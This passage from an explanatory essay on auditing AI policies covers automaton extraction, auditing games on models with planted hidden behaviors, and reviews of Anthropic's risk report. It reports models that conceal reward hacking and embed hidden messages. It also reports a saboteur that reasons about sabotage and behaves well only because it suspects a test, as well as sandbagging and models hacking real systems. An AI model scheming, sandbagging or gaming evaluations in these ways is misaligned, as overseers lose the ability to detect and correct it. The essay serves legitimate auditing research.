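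Angluin proves that for n yes/no features and m rules, this procedure needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. With 20 features and five rules, there are about a million possible states, but the procedure needs at most 6 equivalence queries and 100 membership queries. If the teacher only answered "no", without giving an exception, the number of queries could grow exponentially. The theorem covers only rules that never require a feature to be absent, so "brakes unless the driver is accelerating" would need a separate feature for "not accelerating".

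### Automata from recurrent networks

No real network comes with a teacher who can answer equivalence queries. One substitute is to test each proposal on random sequences. To replace the i-th equivalence query, Angluin's version draws

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

sequences, rounded up. With ε and δ both 0.01, this means 530 sequences for the first proposal and 1,154 for the tenth. The number rises because the chance of wrongly accepting a proposal halves each time, which keeps the total chance below δ. The final automaton then differs from the policy on less than 1% of sequences drawn in the same way, with 99% confidence, which is no longer a proof of equivalence.

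In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) replaced random testing with a guided search. They ran L* on recurrent networks trained to accept or reject sequences of symbols. Membership queries only required running the network. For equivalence queries, they grouped the network's hidden states into a few clusters, which gave a second, rough automaton to compare with the one L* had built.

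When the two automata disagree about a sequence, the method runs the network on it. If L*'s proposal is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample, and L* continues. If the proposal is right, the clusters are too coarse, and the method splits one of them. Every counterexample is therefore a real error in L*'s proposal, but agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either one matches the network.

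Most automata extracted from networks trained to imitate random ten-state automata with three symbols had 10 or 11 states. They agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences, even when the sequences were 1,000 symbols long. Varying the number of hidden units from 50 to 500 made little difference. An older method that divides each hidden unit's range into two intervals often produced more than 60,000 states on the same networks and didn't finish in 1,000 seconds.

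The guided search made the most difference where exceptions were rare. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognize balanced parentheses among 26 letters. With random testing, L* learned one of them only up to two levels of nesting within 400 seconds, and with the guided search it reached eight. A random ten-symbol string from this alphabet consists of five nested pairs about once in 300 trillion draws, so random testing had almost no chance of finding nesting that deep.

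The search also found an unbalanced string that this network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that this network accepted "25.net". Random testing found no exceptions in 400 seconds beyond the example supplied at the start.

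For the email network, the search produced no usable specification. L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this network learned. L* takes time polynomial in the number of states, so it helps little when that number is enormous. It also doesn't tolerate noisy answers, so applying it to a policy that chooses actions at random would first require defining a yes/no behavior, such as "brakes with probability above 90%".

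Researchers have also applied finite-state descriptions to control policies. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues cite 2021 work in which Carr, Jansen and Topcu turned recurrent policies into finite-state controllers and checked these against rules about the order of events. Marzari and colleagues caution that such descriptions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state.

L* itself could query a transformer just as easily, since membership queries only require running the model. The guided equivalence check is harder to transfer because it clusters hidden states of a fixed size, which a transformer doesn't have. Random testing would still work but would miss rare exceptions, as it did with the parentheses.

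## Which direction supports an audit

The exact claim an auditor has to defend determines which query they need. For example, one test drive can show that a car can fail to brake for a pedestrian, but no number of successful drives can prove that it never fails to. The table lists four kinds of claim an auditor may have to make, where P is a region and Q is a behavior.

| Claim | Query | What establishes it |
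|---|---|---|
| The policy can do Q | Inverse | One witness that others can replay |
| The policy never does Q in region P | Forward | A proof that covers all of P, or an exhaustive search of it |
| The policy does Q at a given rate in use | Forward | Independent samples from use, with a confidence interval |
| The policy departs from its written specification here | Inverse, within the states the specification covers | One witness, and a text precise enough to show that it counts |

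Testing ordinary inputs is a poor way to find out what a policy can do. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. An auditor who sent it drafts as an ordinary user would get normal feedback every time, but one bad draft from a self-described Anthropic researcher could reveal the bias. Inverse search is better suited to showing what a policy can do. For example, Li and colleagues searched for prompts that elicit aberrant behaviors listed in a psychology manual and succeeded more than 80% of the time. This shows that the target model can produce those behaviors, but not that it often does.

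For a claim that a model "never" does something, the misleading query is an inverse search that stops early. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking evaluations. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The region to search was a finite set of recorded runs, so a much more thorough check was possible. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is far better evidence than the first search, but it still depends on the filter and on Claude's judgment, and it covers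 only the recorded runs.

An inverse search also overestimates how often a behavior occurs, because it favors inputs that produce the behavior. In the earlier braking example, a search that settled on reflective strips would give a failure rate of 90% instead of 0.2%. For this reason, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) caution in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that absolute scores from the automated tester Petri aren't meaningful.

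To show a departure from a written specification, the auditor has to include the specification's conditions in the query. The US braking standard requires cars to brake for a detected pedestrian at up to 45 mph. A search for "fails to brake for a pedestrian" might return a failure at 60 mph, which doesn't violate that requirement, so the query has to be limited to the speeds the standard covers. This approach works less well when the specification is vague. If it tells a chatbot to be "helpful", two auditors can agree about what a transcript contains but disagree about whether it violates the specification.

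### Audits of models with planted behaviors

An *auditing game* tests auditors on a model with a known fault. One team trains the model to have a hidden behavior, and the auditors try to identify it. The auditors start with neither a region nor a behavior, so they must guess one before they can pose a forward or an inverse query.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, from March 2025. They had trained the target to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaces them with three AI agents:

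- The *investigator* played Marks and colleagues' game. Pooling many runs raised its success rate from 13% to 42%, as mentioned earlier, because single runs tended to fixate on an early hypothesis.
- The *evaluation agent* received a description of a behavior, wrote scenarios and measured how often a model showed it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it.
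- The *red-teaming agent* held hundreds of conversations in parallel and looked for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

The evaluation agent's task is a forward query about a behavior that someone has already named, while the red-teaming agent's is closer to an inverse query. The investigator has to work out the whole rule. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the agents faced different models, but the large gap between 88% and 13% suggests that much of the difficulty is guessing what to ask about. The investigator's figure may be too high, since its developers refined it on the same game.

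Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations, and a semantic search of the training data were key to winning that game. Searching the training data isn't a query about the policy, and an outside auditor may not have access to it.

AuditBench compares tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and made four versions of each. Two versions learned the behavior from sample conversations, and two learned it from invented documents that describe it. The researchers also trained all 56 models not to confess, half with a milder method and half with a stronger one. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

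| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Kind of question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent writes prompts and reads the replies | Forward | 35.5% |
| Petri | The agent reads the 50 most concerning or bizarre transcripts from a search with 106 seed instructions | Inverse | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The target has to continue replies whose first words the helper chose | Forward | 51.6% |
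| User sampling, with a helper model | The target writes messages as if it were the user | Inverse | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues plain text outside the chat format | Neither (it draws out what the target learned) | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations toward honest answers | Changes internals | 22.3% |

User sampling is an unusual inverse query because the target model itself generates candidate inputs. The model that favored Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. Those messages led the agent to use forward queries to test how the model treated users from different AI labs. The agent identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with milder training, but rarely did so with chat alone.

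Text completion leads because of the models that learned from documents, where it succeeded in about 85% of runs, compared with about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. A model trained on descriptions of its own behavior can apparently reproduce them when it continues plain text. Nobody writes such documents about a fault that arises by accident, so the overall success rate of 58% probably overstates how much this tool would help in a real audit.

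Tools that read a model's internals gave mixed results. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, splits activations into features that a person can often name. In one model with a planted bias against AI regulation, it surfaced features related to governance, and the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs with prefilling, and in as many with text completion with a helper. Together, the internal tools and steering raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

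A tool's value in an audit depends on how the agent uses it. Without a helper model to generate many varied inputs, prefilling, user sampling and text completion did no better than chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as the others. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. This difference shows how much an inverse search depends on where it starts, since Petri's default seeds mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

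The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, though a stronger agent might find more. Even these figures overstate the agent's reliability, because an auditor who makes ten guesses and gets one right has also made nine false accusations. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would accuse a clean model.

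Treutlein and colleagues did include clean models. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, classified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit. The sample is small, and coin flips would get all five right once in 32 tries. But Bowman's confidence that a model was a saboteur also separated the two groups, at over 97% for the saboteurs and under 50% for the benign models.

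Petri's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and didn't show up in the averages. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts show clear sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.08, too close to 2 to stand out, but sorting the transcripts by score brings the 20 to the top. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

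The result applies to saboteurs that make no effort to hide, since Treutlein and colleagues did not train theirs to conceal sabotage or recognize tests. They leave both to future work. An auditor who only talks to the model can miss hidden faults. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which talking to the models wasn't enough to identify those that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

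Cryptographic results by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) imply that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a behavior that no efficient search will find. Success rates in auditing games are therefore weak evidence of whether an audit would catch a developer, or an intruder in the training process, who is determined to hide something. To rule out deliberate planting, an auditor needs evidence about who could change the training data and code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly addresses deliberately engineered misalignment in a separate claim.

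### From the audited region to actual use

Auditors examine a policy in different situations from those in which their readers rely on it, and how well a finding carries over depends on its type. A rule proved for a whole region also holds in the part of it that comes up in practice. A witness may lie in a state that never arises, and a sampled rate carries over only if situations occur in the same proportions in use as in the audit. Marzari and colleagues point out that errors can compound over a long run, and even a proved rule about single decisions doesn't cover this.

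General-purpose models may recognize tests, which is a major threat to an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 95% of an audit's scenarios and never mistakes real use for a test, the audit will measure a rate of 0.5% instead of the true 10%. The 459 runs that can certify 99% purity would then find no misbehavior about 10% of the time. If the model recognizes 99.9% of the scenarios, they would find none about 96% of the time. More runs of the same kind don't correct the error, because most of the inputs the audit samples contain signs of a test.

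A transcript from Treutlein and colleagues shows how this could happen. An employee in the scenario pressed a saboteur to deploy another AI model without authorization. In its written reasoning, the saboteur referred to its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. It considered that the request might be a test, in which case refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It looked up the authorization the employee had cited, found that it didn't exist, and refused. An auditor who recorded only actions would have counted this as correct behavior.

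Test recognition also makes improvements hard to interpret. In the hacking battery described earlier, Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code far less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Either would lower the rate inside the test, so the lower rate can't show which explanation is right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game published alignment benchmarks.

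A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. An auditor therefore can't dismiss bad behavior because the model believed it was in a test, since the model can hold that belief when the consequences are real.

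Changed tools and prompts can have as large an effect. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs sometimes sabotaged coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic when the tasks ran in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, but did so less in a set of coding tasks that didn't use it. In AuditBench, the document-trained models show their planted behavior when a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) tells them that they are PRISM-4, the fictitious model in the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues supplied this prompt in every audit. An auditor who left it out might have been testing the model while the behavior was inactive. A rule about such a model should therefore specify the system prompt and the tools as part of its region.

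### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes claims that go far beyond anything in the table. It claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in Anthropic's models, and that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. Both claims are close to "the policy never does Q", where the region includes every use of the model and nobody has fully described the behavior Q. No query can prove this for a large language model, so Anthropic combines an alignment assessment with arguments from its experience with earlier models, its training processes and its monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, and that context-specific misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

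METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version, so their conclusions don't rest on queries of their own. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its feedback.

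Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. They also thought less of Anthropic's monitoring than they would have from the public evidence alone, because of examples missing from the public version.

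The reviewers could thus accept the conclusion without accepting much of the argument for it. Their reason will also probably weaken as models improve, and it assumes that the models aren't hiding abilities, but Anthropic says they might be. The sandbagging result suggests that an auditor limited to conversation could miss hidden abilities.

METR had much better access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different sections, so better access may not be why the second could dispute a more specific point. Anthropic says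 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun to give a METR team employee-like access.

Outside review can help even before the reviewers reach a conclusion. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

Cotra worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. This is a strong objection to auditing a broad claim like "the risk is low". It is a weaker objection to auditing narrower claims, such as a stated rate of cheating on a defined sample of real coding sessions, because an auditor with access to the sessions could check that rate.

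### Rules or witnesses

The best argument for building an audit on forward rules is that a single rule can describe infinitely many states, including ones that nobody has tested individually. People can also read the rule and compare it with the matching line of the written specification. If the standard requires braking at up to 45 mph and the recovered rule covers only speeds up to 40, the gap is obvious. A reader couldn't work out where the car is safe from a list of a thousand separate failures.

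This argument works well for small controllers, where a solver can prove the rule. For a general-purpose model, a rule covers only the kinds of scenario that somebody thought to write. In one of AuditBench's planted behaviors, the model embeds hidden messages about AI welfare, but only when it believes it is generating synthetic data. An auditor checking a written specification line by line would probably never test that condition. A rule can also be readable because it leaves out the exceptions, as several of the rule sets extracted from control policies did.

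Witnesses have the advantage of requiring little trust in the auditor, because anyone with access to the policy can run the input again, whatever method produced it. They also give the developer something definite to investigate. Bowman's audit depended on witnesses. Two saboteurs looked ordinary on average across thousands of transcripts, but a few individual transcripts were enough to justify trying to block their deployment.

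Replaying a witness requires the same model version, system prompt and tools. Even then, a model that samples its replies may not repeat the behavior. If the behavior occurs in 2% of runs on an input, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 replays will show it. The auditor should therefore report both the input and how often it produces the behavior.

A witness also doesn't show how far the problem extends, and a developer can train the model to stop failing on that input without removing the behavior. Similarly, after Sheshadri and colleagues trained models against confessing, the models admitted to their planted behaviors far less often but still showed them more than the original Llama model did. To check whether a repair worked, an auditor has to test new inputs from the region around the witness, which requires some idea of what that region is.
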